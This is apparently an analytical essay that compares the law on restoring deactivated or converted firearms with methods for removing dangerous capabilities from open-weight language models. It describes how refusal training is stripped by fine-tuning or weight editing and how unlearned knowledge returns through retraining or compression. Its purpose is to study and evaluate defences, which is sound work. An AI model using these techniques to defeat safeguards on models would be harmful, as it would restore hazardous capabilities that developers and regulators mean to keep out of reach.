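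In July 2016 a gunman in Munich killed nine people with a Glock pistol. Florquin and King describe the pistol as a reactivated gun bought on the dark web. But Jongleux and Florquin (2020), in *Monitoring the Response to Converted Firearms in Europe*, say that a Slovak seller first sold it as a Flobert weapon and that someone converted it before it was sold on the dark web. Florquin worked on both studies, so the later description is probably a correction.

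Flobert guns date from the nineteenth century, when people used them for indoor target practice. They fire very small, low-powered rounds. Slovak companies had begun altering modern pistols and automatic rifles to fire only this ammunition, which made the guns subject to much lighter controls. The Munich gun therefore appears to have belonged to a different legal category from Coulibaly's, but to have come through the same kind of trade.

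### How many guns the police got back

Operation Mars is part of EMPACT, a programme through which European police forces coordinate against organised crime. One of its investigations, between 2015 and 2019, concerned a Polish group that had bought more than 1,200 convertible guns from one Slovak company for the Dutch black market. The group stored them in Poland and restored some there. A Czech accomplice carried others to the Netherlands in his luggage on long-distance buses. By 2019 investigators had recovered only about half the guns.

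A German investigation that began with seven Glock pistols led police to conclude that the same criminals had bought as many as 846 convertible guns. By mid-2019 police had recovered only 74 of them, in 34 separate cases.

Both totals cover only purchases that police managed to trace. In June 2019 Slovakia had more than 200 registered dealers selling Flobert conversions or acoustic expansion weapons, but only ten kept electronic records that investigators could use. Some buyers showed lost, stolen or forged identity documents. An identity check at the counter did little by itself to stop a determined buyer or to help police find the gun later.

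### From one kind of gun to the next

Slovakia's 2015 law banned online sales of acoustic expansion weapons and required their registration with the police. The trade quickly shifted to Flobert conversions. In 2014 acoustic expansion weapons had made up about half the firearms sold by one of the country's largest gun shops. Flobert conversions accounted for 70 per cent of its sales from July 2015 to March 2016 and reached 80 per cent over the following year. Dutch officials told Jongleux and Florquin that organised crime groups had probably begun testing how easily they could convert the Flobert guns back in late 2015, within months of the new law. Dutch seizures of Flobert guns rose sharply from 2016.

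These percentages measure each type of weapon's share of the shop's sales, not the number sold. If total sales fell after 2015, fewer convertible guns may have left the country even as Flobert weapons took a larger share. Displacement is still hard to doubt, because the change was fast and companies were often altering the same models of gun in a slightly different way.

Some Slovak sellers tried a third product, modern guns altered to load from the muzzle like antiques. Few criminals wanted them, and Jongleux and Florquin suggest that this was because they were harder to restore. If so, buyers were choosing the guns that were easiest to restore. At least one of the muzzle-loaders was still used in a shooting in Slovakia.

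The new law also did less than intended to keep the old product from being restored. In early 2016 a reporter posing as a wholesale customer obtained AFG's description of the altered rifle it was then selling. A German arms expert who studied the description estimated that someone with ordinary metalworking knowledge could restore the gun in five or six hours. The earlier French estimate was two hours. The estimates are only loosely comparable because they came from different people and assumed different levels of skill, but even the longer one is less than a day's work.

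Alarm pistols have a longer history of conversion. Portuguese police seized 138 converted ones in 1999 and another 3,039 over the next ten years. By 2010 criminals in the Netherlands had used at least 1,500 of one Italian model, the Tanfoglio GT 28. Its maker stopped producing it, but near-identical copies, mostly or entirely Turkish, took its place. In 2008 Turkey set manufacturing rules for alarm guns sold at home but exempted exports, and some manufacturers kept making less restricted versions for foreign buyers. From about 2010 Turkish models were the most common converted alarm guns in Europe.

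The alarm pistol trade was therefore thriving before the Slovak guns became notorious, so the later crackdowns cannot have caused all of it. But tighter control elsewhere does seem to have encouraged it. The Brussels Times' *Several arms traffickers arrested in Europe-wide police operation* says criminals increasingly turn to converted alarm pistols as illegal firearms become harder and more expensive to get. Police seized 1,621 weapons in the 31-country operation it describes.

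Operation Bosphorus, the counterpart of Mars for alarm weapons, tracked Turkish pistols that people bought legally in Bulgaria and smuggled to countries with stricter rules. In its first phase, in 2016, police made 245 arrests and seized 556 alarm weapons, 131 of them already converted. Most of those arrested were minor criminals, and only 2 per cent had bought more than ten guns. In the second phase, police found that traffickers were using express parcel services.

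Police have continued to run large operations. Gordon (2022) reports that one in December 2021 involved 24 countries and seized 1,534 firearms, and that Turkey had by then changed its law. Albanian Daily News' *Almost 1400 Firearms Removed from Circulation in 16 European Countries* describes another that recovered 495 alarm and signal weapons, some of them converted. The EU has had a technical standard for alarm guns since 2019, but in June 2025 the Council of the European Union declared in its *Council conclusions on combating trafficking of weapons and fighting threats* (2025) that the threat from converted ones "continues to grow", and asked the European Commission to consider revising the rules.

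The next shift may already be under way. In June 2025 police found two counterfeit pistols hidden in a car travelling from Switzerland to France. Albanian Daily News' *Ten Arrested in Crackdown on Counterfeit Firearms Trafficking Route from Türkiye* reports that the discovery led them to a network trafficking counterfeit and converted guns from Turkey.

### Are deactivated guns still coming back?

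There is fairly good evidence that the stricter European rules for deactivated guns worked. Most of the experts Jongleux and Florquin interviewed for their 2020 study said deactivated guns were no longer common in seizures and did not seem to be a significant source of trafficking. Florquin and King had already reported that French examiners rarely saw reactivated guns after the standards became stricter.

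For VRT NWS's *Have things changed after Paris attacks?*, the Belgian journalist Tom Van de Weghe went to the Slovak shop that had sold Coulibaly's guns and easily bought a Kalashnikov made in 1985, certified as meeting the new European rules. He carried it home in his luggage without difficulty and took it to an arms factory in Liège. The factory found that the gun had been properly deactivated and would never be usable again. Van de Weghe concluded that the European legislation had worked.

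The result is encouraging, but it concerns one gun. The factory had the expertise to judge the alteration, though VRT NWS does not describe anyone there trying to reverse it. The purchase also did not test the category that had failed, because Van de Weghe bought a deactivated gun and Coulibaly's were acoustic expansion weapons, which the deactivation rules had never covered. His purchase shows that a Slovak seller supplied at least one gun that met the strict standard, but not whether the same shop's Flobert conversions were any safer.

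The experts' statement rests on wider experience, but the records behind it are incomplete. Police laboratories do not systematically examine seized guns, and in France they examined fewer than half in 2015 and 2016. Where examination is less thorough, a clerk may record a restored gun under its original make without noting that it was ever deactivated. The experts would probably have noticed a large influx of restored guns, but they could have missed a small but steady supply.

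Later evidence broadly supports them. Stojanovski and Srbinovski, writing in March 2026 for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation in Geneva, report far fewer cases of trafficking in Czech and Slovak conversions than at the peak between 2010 and 2016. Investigative journalists in Slovakia told them that foreign colleagues kept asking about the problem, but that they themselves had not found it on the old scale for three or four years. However, Czech police told the same researchers that "almost every investigation is about deactivated weapons".

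The two findings may be compatible. Guns that met only the older, weaker standards are still around, and sellers have offered some in classified advertisements in France and Germany. Jongleux and Florquin also found that most people restoring guns in the Czech Republic were collectors and hobbyists testing their skill, usually on deactivated models, with no criminal purpose. Czech police could therefore be opening many cases over restored guns without many of those guns reaching gangs.

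Large conversion networks also still exist. In 2020 officers at the Dutch port of Hoek van Holland found 22 converted Flobert guns in a vehicle bound for Britain. The investigation led to six arrests and the seizure of about 350 converted weapons in 2021. The network had sent an estimated 1,500 weapons to seven EU countries. In 2024 Hungarian and Slovak police arrested dealers who had shipped 600 weapons to Sweden, Spain and South Africa.

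Nobody can reliably measure the overall trend. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reports "a major data gap" on illegal firearms and would require member states to record a minimum set of facts about every gun they seize. The Commission also considered creating an EU-wide offence of illicit reactivation, but left it out of its preferred option because it judged that the broader package containing the offence would burden member states disproportionately.

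### A weak category beside a strict one

Slovak shops could legally sell guns that were much easier to restore than properly deactivated ones, so buyers who wanted a working gun had no need to restore one that met the strict deactivation standard. Tightening that standard further would not have kept any of the rifles from Coulibaly.

In 2017 the EU amended its firearms directive so that a gun altered to fire blanks stays in its original legal category. An automatic rifle banned for civilians remains banned, however many obstructions a gunsmith puts inside it. But the amendment did not mention Flobert conversions by name, and at least one member state initially planned to put them all in a less strictly controlled category. A rule that lists particular alterations gives sellers a reason to devise others. It would be safer to base any relaxation of the controls on how hard the gun is to restore,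 whatever the seller calls it.

A language model that has only had refusal training resembles an acoustic expansion weapon, because its dangerous ability still works. If a government created a demanding certificate for capability removal but let developers publish equally able models with only refusal training, anyone who wanted the dangerous ability would download one of those. The pressure for such an exemption would come largely from people with honest purposes. Many biologists will want a model that knows a lot about viruses, just as re-enactors wanted guns that could fire blanks.

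Closing a weak category can help even when buyers switch to something else, if the replacement is less capable. Of 930 guns that the French gendarmerie's laboratory examined in the year to October 2016, 72 were converted alarm guns and only 12 were restored acoustic expansion weapons. A criminal with a converted alarm pistol is generally less dangerous than one with an automatic rifle. But someone who switches from a certified model to an uncertified one may get a model that is just as capable.

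## How does the law decide that restoring a weapon is too easy?

If controls on a gun depend on how hard it is to restore, lawmakers have to decide how much difficulty is enough. British, European and American rules all describe this threshold in words rather than in hours or money. Engineers who test the security of computer products have a similar problem and use a points system.

When a court finds that someone could "readily" restore a gun, the gun counts as a weapon and the owner needs whatever permission a weapon requires. A court that counts even a long, difficult restoration as "ready" therefore sets a strict standard for deactivation, because a gun is free of these controls only if restoring it would take even more effort.

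### Skill and tools in Britain and the EU

Britain's Firearms Act 1982 covers imitation firearms, such as blank-firing pistols, that someone could "readily" convert into real ones. An imitation qualifies if a person could convert it without special skill in making or adapting guns and without tools beyond those that people commonly use for building and maintenance work at home. Neither condition limits how long the conversion may take. Read literally, the Act therefore covers an imitation that an unskilled person would need six months to convert with household tools, but not one that they could convert in five minutes with a tool few households own.

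The Law Commission called this test out of date in 2015, because people can now buy a wide range of equipment on the internet, whether or not anyone uses it for home repairs. It proposed asking instead whether the necessary tools were "readily available". Prosecutors and the police ballistics service agreed, although the prosecutors, like the Scottish Government, wondered how a court would assess availability. The Deactivated Weapon Association objected that the internet makes practically any tool readily available. The Gun Trade Association supported the change but thought "special skill" had also become almost impossible to define, because instructions are so easy to find.

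In reply, the Law Commission described its test as "a floor and not a ceiling". The Home Office could decide whether to prohibit a whole type of imitation based on which tools an ordinary person in Britain can get. In an individual case, a jury could also consider the defendant's access to better tools through a job. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the conversion needed no special skill, and owners with no reason to suspect that their imitation was convertible would keep their existing defence.

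The objection still has some force, because without a limit on price, the range of tools that count would grow as new online shops opened, and an imitation could become illegal without anyone altering it. But people who want to convert guns can use those shops too, so leaving them out of the test would understate the danger. Several respondents, including senior judges, wanted more weight on whether the owner intended to convert the gun. The Law Commission recommended a separate offence of possessing articles with that intention, and kept the convertibility test for the object itself. That seems right, since officials cannot use a future buyer's intentions to classify a product before it goes on sale.

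The European Commission's "ordinary tools" standard covers equipment but not skill or time. A hobbyist and a retired gunsmith might get very different results with the same tools.

### The war trophies

American soldiers brought many captured guns home from the Second World War. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, people who transferred machine guns and certain other weapons needed advance approval and had to pay a $200 tax each time. In 1945 the government set up a scheme that let returning servicemen keep "deactivated war trophies", or DEWATs. In *DEWAT Firearms and How They Are Regulated Under Federal Law*, the lawyers Ficaretta and Reeves trace the scheme's history through the rulings of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority that ran it.

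Under a 1955 ruling, a registered trophy became a "harmless ordnance curio", and was no longer legally a firearm, once its owner had it deactivated, usually by welding, under an IRS investigator's supervision. In 1957 the IRS stressed that a gun welded in exactly the same way without an investigator present was still a firearm, though perhaps one exempt from the transfer tax. From July 1958 the IRS accepted only guns that their owners already held lawfully, and it no longer required approval for later transfers of a properly deactivated trophy.

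The Gun Control Act of 1968 changed this arrangement by extending the definition of a machine gun to include the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. Welding a barrel shut leaves the receiver in place, so a gun deactivated this way was legally a machine gun again. The Act also defined an "unserviceable" firearm as one that cannot fire and cannot readily be restored to firing condition. The owner of an unserviceable gun was exempt from the transfer tax but still had to register the gun and get approval before transferring it.

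Congress allowed a 30-day amnesty, starting on 1 November 1968, in which people could register weapons without penalty, because the Supreme Court had ruled earlier that year in *Haynes* that the existing registration rule forced owners to incriminate themselves. According to ATF, the federal firearms bureau, the ruling made the 1934 Act "virtually unenforceable". Owners registered more than 60,000 firearms during the amnesty, including some that were not trophies.

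The people worst affected were those who had bought a trophy from its original owner. The IRS had said that such sales needed no approval, so many buyers had no papers in their own names. Ficaretta and Reeves say that ATF recognises a DEWAT registration only if the gun is still with the person who first registered it, or if a later owner re-registered it during the amnesty. A buyer who followed the official advice in 1960 and missed the announcement in 1968 may therefore have left contraband to their heirs.

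In *United States v. Whalen* (1972), a judge in the Southern District of New York considered charges against Robert Whalen, a former police officer with no hint of criminal connections, who had tried to sell his collection of nine souvenir machine guns and machine pistols through a public advertisement. Whalen had arranged for the barrels to be welded shut, but only one gun was on the official DEWAT list. The judge accepted that the 1968 Act had put people who relied on the earlier assurances "in jeopardy of unwitting violation of law". He refused to dismiss the charges, but suggested that proof of good-faith reliance might help Whalen at trial over the listed gun. He also guessed that Congress wanted even unserviceable guns registered because it worried that skilled gunsmiths would restore them or use them for parts.

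The IRS had certified a procedure, but nobody involved seems to have measured how long a welded trophy would take to restore. Congress then made the difficulty of restoration largely irrelevant for machine guns by tying their status to a part that welding does not remove. This rule is easy to apply, but it treats a thoroughly welded gun much like a working one. Deactivation may also be temporary, since an owner can apply to ATF for permission to restore a DEWAT, which collectors then call a "REWAT".

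### How many hours count as "readily"?

The 1968 definition of a machine gun also includes any weapon that "can be readily restored to shoot" automatically. Congress did not define "readily", so judges had to.

In *United States v. Smith* (1973), the Eighth Circuit heard an appeal from a criminal conviction involving a Thompson submachine gun that Larry Smith had sold. A former owner had registered the gun as unserviceable, with its barrel welded. The only witness on how hard it would be to restore, a government firearms officer, estimated that the work would take an eight-hour day in a properly equipped machine shop. The trial judge called the issue "a matter of judgment" and, considering the purpose of the law, found that the gun was readily restorable. The appeals court agreed. Neither court discussed whether Smith had access to a machine shop.

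*United States v. TRW Rifle 7.62×51mm Caliber, One Model 14 Serial 593006* (9th Cir. 2006) concerned a rifle that a dealer had rebuilt from pieces of scrapped military M-14s so that it no longer fired automatically. ATF restored automatic fire to an identical rifle in 45 minutes. The owner's expert, who ran the company that had rebuilt the rifle, said the government had left out a step and that the full job would take about two hours. The judges accepted his figure but still ruled against the owner. Using a 1961 dictionary, they concluded that "readily" could mean either reasonably fast or fairly easy. They held that a two-hour job with "ordinary tools" was both, even if it took a skilled worker and some simple welding.

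The European rule uses the same phrase but doesn't specify whether the phrase covers welding equipment. Someone who can't restore a gun with hand tools may be able to do so by welding, so the phrase could describe two quite different standards.

A month before the Ninth Circuit ruled, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had decided that a six-hour restoration still counted as "ready" for a similar rifle from the same company. Judges had now accepted two, six and eight hours, and none had needed to set a maximum. An owner whose gun would take two weeks to restore could not tell from these decisions whether it was a machine gun. *What Are "Firearms" Under the NFA?*, a chapter of ATF's own handbook, warns that "case law is not specific".

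The hours are also hard to compare, because a day in a machine shop involves far more resources than a day at a kitchen table. Courts also differ on whose skills and equipment count. In Whalen's case, the government said that six of the nine guns were repairable. The judge replied that prosecutors would have to prove at trial that Whalen himself could have had the guns readily restored, not just that government experts could restore them with government resources. This is fair to a defendant, but it means that the same gun could count as a machine gun if a machinist owned it but not if a clerk did. The Eighth Circuit and Ninth Circuit instead considered what a competent person with suitable equipment could do. Their approach makes more sense for anything that changes hands, especially model weights that anyone can download.

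### A kit, a starter gun and a heap of sand

The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm to include any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. Few people at the time could afford the equipment to make a reliable gun at home, but by the 2010s companies were selling kits of parts that buyers could assemble, often with no background check or serial number. Police forces submitted about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that brought many kits under the Act. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued, arguing that the definition could never apply to a kit.

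ATF borrowed its definition of "readily" almost word for word from the Sixth Circuit's 2006 decision: a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the most so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) and the court's own opinion, officials then consider:

- how long the work takes and how easy it is;
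- the expertise and equipment it requires;
- which parts are missing and how easily someone could get them;
- the expense, the scope of the work and whether it is feasible.

A company that asks ATF to classify a product must also submit any instructions, templates and marketing material it supplies to buyers. This is sensible, because a good guide can replace a lot of expertise. But the list of factors has no weights, so an official who finds that a conversion is quick but expensive, or cheap but difficult, has to decide which matters more.

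In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, first cited an ATF test in which a person who had never seen one popular kit before used it to produce a working pistol in 21 minutes, with common tools and publicly available videos. He then compared the kit with a starter gun, the blank-firing pistol that officials use at races. Congress had named starter guns in the definition, and someone without specialised knowledge can convert one in less than an hour. Since the kit took no more time, skill or equipment to convert, it was readily convertible too.

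With a comparison of this kind, a court doesn't have to put a number on each factor. The comparison gives a clear answer for anything at least as easy to convert as the reference object, but no answer for anything harder. Gorsuch acknowledged this with the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as someone removes the grains. Some kits would be too incomplete or too laborious to count. The manufacturers had argued that no kit could qualify, so the Supreme Court only had to find one that did, and it left the outer limit for later cases.

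The dissenters thought the rule went beyond the Act. Justice Thomas added that if the wording was unclear, judges should prefer the narrower reading, as they traditionally do to protect people who might face criminal charges. The majority replied that the wording clearly covered at least some kits. This is convincing for the pistol that took 21 minutes to build, but it leaves a seller unsure whether a kit that takes a weekend is covered.

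### Adding up the points

Governments and companies use the Common Criteria, an international standard, to certify the security of products such as smartcards and network equipment. A laboratory looks for ways to break the product and then rates how much each successful attack demanded of the attacker. The rating is called the attack potential. The manual for evaluators, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), calculates it by adding points for five factors:

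- **Elapsed time** covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. It ranges from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months.
- **Expertise** ranges from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team of experts in different fields.
- **Knowledge of the target** ranges from 0 for public information to 11 for secrets that only a few individuals hold.
- **Window of opportunity** means how much access the attacker needs to the product, and how many samples. It ranges from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access.
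- **Equipment** ranges from 0 for standard items to 9 for several kinds of custom-built equipment.

Suppose a company makes an electronic lock for hospital medicine cabinets. An expert at a laboratory opens one after three weeks. She needs documents that the company shares only under a confidentiality agreement, about a week's access to the lock, and some specialised equipment. A year later, somebody publishes the documents and a program that automates the attack. A reasonably competent technician can now prepare in two days and open the lock in an hour with an ordinary laptop.

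| Factor | Expert's attack | Points | After publication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 | Two days | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate | 4 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **21** | | **5** |

The manual divides the totals into bands according to the attack potential needed: "Basic" (0 to 9), "Enhanced-Basic" (10 to 13), "Moderate" (14 to 19), "High" (20 to 24) and "Beyond High" (above 24). At 21 points, the lock would pass every level of vulnerability testing except the most demanding. At 5 points it would fail every level, even though the lock itself had not changed. One sufficiently easy attack is enough to fail a product, because the evaluators do not average across attacks.

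Smartcard evaluators pay particular attention to publication, so they score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, then add the two scores (Joint Interpretation Library, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, 2020). GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips, compares the smartcard scale with the general one. Smartcard evaluators can award up to 6 points for time spent finding an attack and up to 10 for repeating it, so the work that every new attacker must do counts for more. GlobalPlatform also warns that attacks on connected devices are "catastrophic" when they scale, and that evaluators do not really consider attacks in several parts.

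The points look more scientific than they are. The Common Criteria manual states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Some of the results are odd. A layman who needs more than six months, with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment, scores 19. A team of experts from several fields who finish within a day using several kinds of custom-built equipment scores 17, even though far fewer people could assemble such a team. In a worked example, the manual gives an attack on a short numeric passcode a score of 1 and describes it as below "Basic", but the table of bands starts "Basic" at 0. The example may be left over from an earlier edition.

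The same table can be applied roughly to the guns in the American cases. Smith's submachine gun would score 0 for a day's work, perhaps 3 for a proficient machinist and 4 for the machine shop, for a total of 7. The rebuilt M-14 might score 3. Both scores fall in the lowest band, so both guns would fail at every level, which agrees with the verdicts. But the table gives every job of up to a day the same score for time, so it doesn't distinguish two hours of work from eight. A points system for guns would need finer steps at the bottom of the scale.

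### Judgment or a fixed score?

Open-ended wording has lasted well. Congress chose "readily" in 1968, and judges could still apply it in 2025 to kits that depended on 3D printing and new plastics. The British reference to home maintenance was more specific and looked outdated within 33 years. But under flexible wording, people may learn where the limit is only after a prosecution or lawsuit, and a ruling about one gun may be of little help in judging the next.

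A fixed number works best when it measures something physical. The British definition of a firearm uses the word "lethal", and expert witnesses in court relied on completely different tests of what that meant. The Law Commission recommended settling the question with a fixed threshold for muzzle energy, the energy of the projectile as it leaves the barrel. Scientists disagreed about how much energy is lethal, and some respondents said that neither of the proposed thresholds was scientifically accurate. The Law Commission still wanted a fixed threshold because any laboratory could check a gun against it.

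The effort of restoring a gun or breaking a lock depends on who is trying and what they already know. No instrument measures it, so a points system still relies on judgment. If a second evaluator thought the woman who opened the medicine cabinet was only "proficient", the lock's score would fall from 21 to 18, and its rating from "High" to "Moderate". But the two evaluators would know exactly what they disagreed about. When a judge just declares that eight hours is "ready", it is much harder to see which assumption to challenge.

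Scores also go out of date as attackers' tools and knowledge improve. The smartcard rules have needed new editions, and *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), issued by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a second version. It would probably work best to put a broad test such as "readily" in the law and the points in a technical document that experts revise regularly. Regulators would then have to decide in advance what happens to products that passed under the old points, which the American government failed to do for the buyers of war trophies.

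## Which methods remove a capability, and which only suppress it?

The effort needed to restore a capability depends first on what the developer did to the model. Some methods change only how a finished model responds, others try to erase part of what it has learned, and the most expensive keep a model from learning the dangerous material at all. Researchers compare these methods by trying to restore the capability, usually through fine-tuning, and counting the steps it takes. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.

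### Refusals and false answers

Refusal training is the shallowest method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes it as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and so can directly editing the weights, which according to Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* (2026) takes minutes on consumer hardware. Versions with the refusals removed appear within days of the release of almost every popular open model.

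Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, accepts that attackers will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the answers they then get unreliable. During training he repeatedly simulates the removal and teaches the model, only in that state, to give fluent answers that get a critical detail wrong. Other training targets preserve the intact model's refusals and ordinary abilities. In a harmless trial of the mechanism, a model learned to print a marker phrase once its refusals were gone. It printed the phrase in 0.55 per cent of responses while intact and in 99.98 per cent after an attack.

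He then tested the method on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the criteria he had set beforehand. Once stripped, those seven made a fatal error in 51 to 90 per cent of their answers, a rate 27 to 84 percentage points higher than that of stripped models without the training.

But the correct knowledge is still in the weights. By asking one model the same question 64 times and combining the answers, Russinovich got a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of the test prompts, and some other models yielded much more. His defence doesn't stop someone from tricking the intact model into answering, and it fails if the developer has already published the original version. Because a wrong procedure may itself be dangerous, he says safe use would need closer supervision of the false answers than he managed.

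A certifier who strips the refusals and gets mostly wrong answers could easily conclude that this method removed the knowledge. Russinovich used multiple-choice questions to check that the knowledge was still there, and a certifier would have to do something similar.

### Deleted or hidden?

Machine unlearning tries to delete selected knowledge from a finished model. Much of the research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). To avoid spreading dangerous information, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that precedes hazardous knowledge or is closely related to it. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because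 the model may know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them.

The same researchers introduced the unlearning method now known as RMU. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces activations pointing in a random direction, while activations for ordinary text stay close to what they were. Li and colleagues reported that WMDP scores fell sharply, most general ability remained intact, and adversarial attacks had not recovered the knowledge. They were mainly considering closed models, whose users cannot access the weights.

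These results left open whether the knowledge had been removed or only suppressed. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model unlearns that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, and a model trained in that world had gone through the same unlearning, its weights should not differ in any predictable way from the first model's. Mathematically, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, meaning that the weights θ, after the unlearning process U, share no information with the answer Y.

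Deeb and Roger devised a practical test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only suppresses them. They take a large set of unrelated facts that the model has supposedly unlearned, such as the dates of historical events, and retrain it on four fifths of them. Knowing the date of one event does not help with the date of another, so the retraining cannot teach the model the remaining fifth. If the model then gets those right as well, they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

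They applied the test to three unlearning methods, including RMU, mostly on a model with eight billion parameters. After retraining on 628 facts, the unlearned models answered questions about the other facts with at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. More aggressive unlearning did not help much. Even when they applied RMU strongly enough to ruin the model's performance on other material, retraining still recovered most of the dates.

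The methods did better on invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate fell below 35 per cent, not far above guessing among four options. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be more superficial than knowledge from pretraining, so a developer who demonstrates unlearning on facts added by fine-tuning will probably overstate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

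Recovering nothing in the test does not prove deletion, because a method that hid each fact separately, in a different part of the model, might also pass. The test also needs facts that do not help anyone guess the others. Deeb and Roger point out that this makes it unsuitable for a skill such as coding, because practice on some programming problems teaches a model to solve others.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also reveal unlearned knowledge in that reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU appeared to work on such models when researchers looked only at the final answers, but that sensitive information remained in the written reasoning. The unlearning also often damaged the models' ability to reason.

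### Unlearning that compression reverses

Unlearning can also fail without an attacker. Most people who run an open model first compress it, often by 4-bit quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of 16 values and cuts the memory the model needs to about a quarter. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, applied six unlearning methods to a model with eight billion parameters, then compressed the results. Where unlearning had substantially lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions, compression raised it again by as much as five to seven percentage points.

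Compression can undo unlearning because unlearning spreads its changes over all eight billion weights, moving each by only about 0.000002. Compression rounds the weights to values at least 0.0008 apart, a gap nearly 400 times as large, so it cancels most of the changes. The effects of some unlearning methods did survive compression, but those methods had lowered the scores by only 1.6 points on average before compression.

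Sadhu and colleagues propose a remedy that traces which parts of the network produce the hazardous answers, changes only those, and makes every change large enough to survive the rounding used in compression. Compressing the model then lowered the score by a further four points. But a method that survives rounding may still fail against someone who deliberately retrains the model, because rounding is not aimed at recovering the capability. A certifier would need to test against both compression and retraining, since a developer could honestly measure a removal in the full-size model that most users never run.

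### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, a method meant to make unlearning withstand fine-tuning by simulating such attacks during training. TAR starts with a model that has already undergone unlearning or refusal training. In each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much of the dangerous ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less of it. A second training objective preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

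The result depended heavily on the training objective. Training the model to make the attacker's errors as large as possible taught it to spoil only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. Training it to be as uncertain as possible about the hazardous material eventually blocked the simulated attack from beginning to end.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models with up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training. They reported that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and resisted tampering far better than 12 other safeguards. But their main comparison averages results across the attacks, and an attacker can choose whichever works best.

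The defence has not held up well. Deeb and Roger note that the original tests already showed it was vulnerable to a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute and adjusts only a small number of weights, and Russinovich cites later attacks that broke it. Rehearsal covers only the attacks its designers thought of.

### Copying the model without the capability

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that helps explain why changes to a finished model are so fragile. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. A tester who could only ask the models questions could not have told which one had once known Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned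 both on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the other.

They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated. The hidden Korean ability was evidently in the old weights and did not pass through the outputs.

Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, may make unlearning last. A developer can suppress a capability by ordinary unlearning and then distil the result into a new model, which does not inherit any of the capability that remains hidden in the old weights. Lee and colleagues found that models made this way relearned far more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model whose training data had never contained the unwanted material.

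A fresh model is expensive to train, so they also tried a cheaper version, which damages the old model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are a mixture:

(1 − α) × the unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model the developer discards. The model is unchanged at α = 0, and training restarts from scratch at α = 1 with full-strength noise. Raising α increased resistance but also increased the computing power needed for the repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power that retraining required and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

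These figures come from tiny models and artificial tasks. On a real model with two billion parameters, the method made unlearning of WMDP's biology and cyber questions harder to reverse, but the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 4.88 per cent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015 per cent as much text as in pretraining. Developers often distil large models into cheaper ones anyway, so they could add an unlearning stage beforehand at little extra cost.

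### Leaving the material out of the training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data keeps the model from learning it, so nobody has to find that knowledge in the finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a large dataset using less than 1 per cent of the computing power they spent on training. Deeb and Roger (2024) had dismissed the approach as impractical because pretraining datasets are so large.

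The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90 per cent of the documents searched contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, assessed the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

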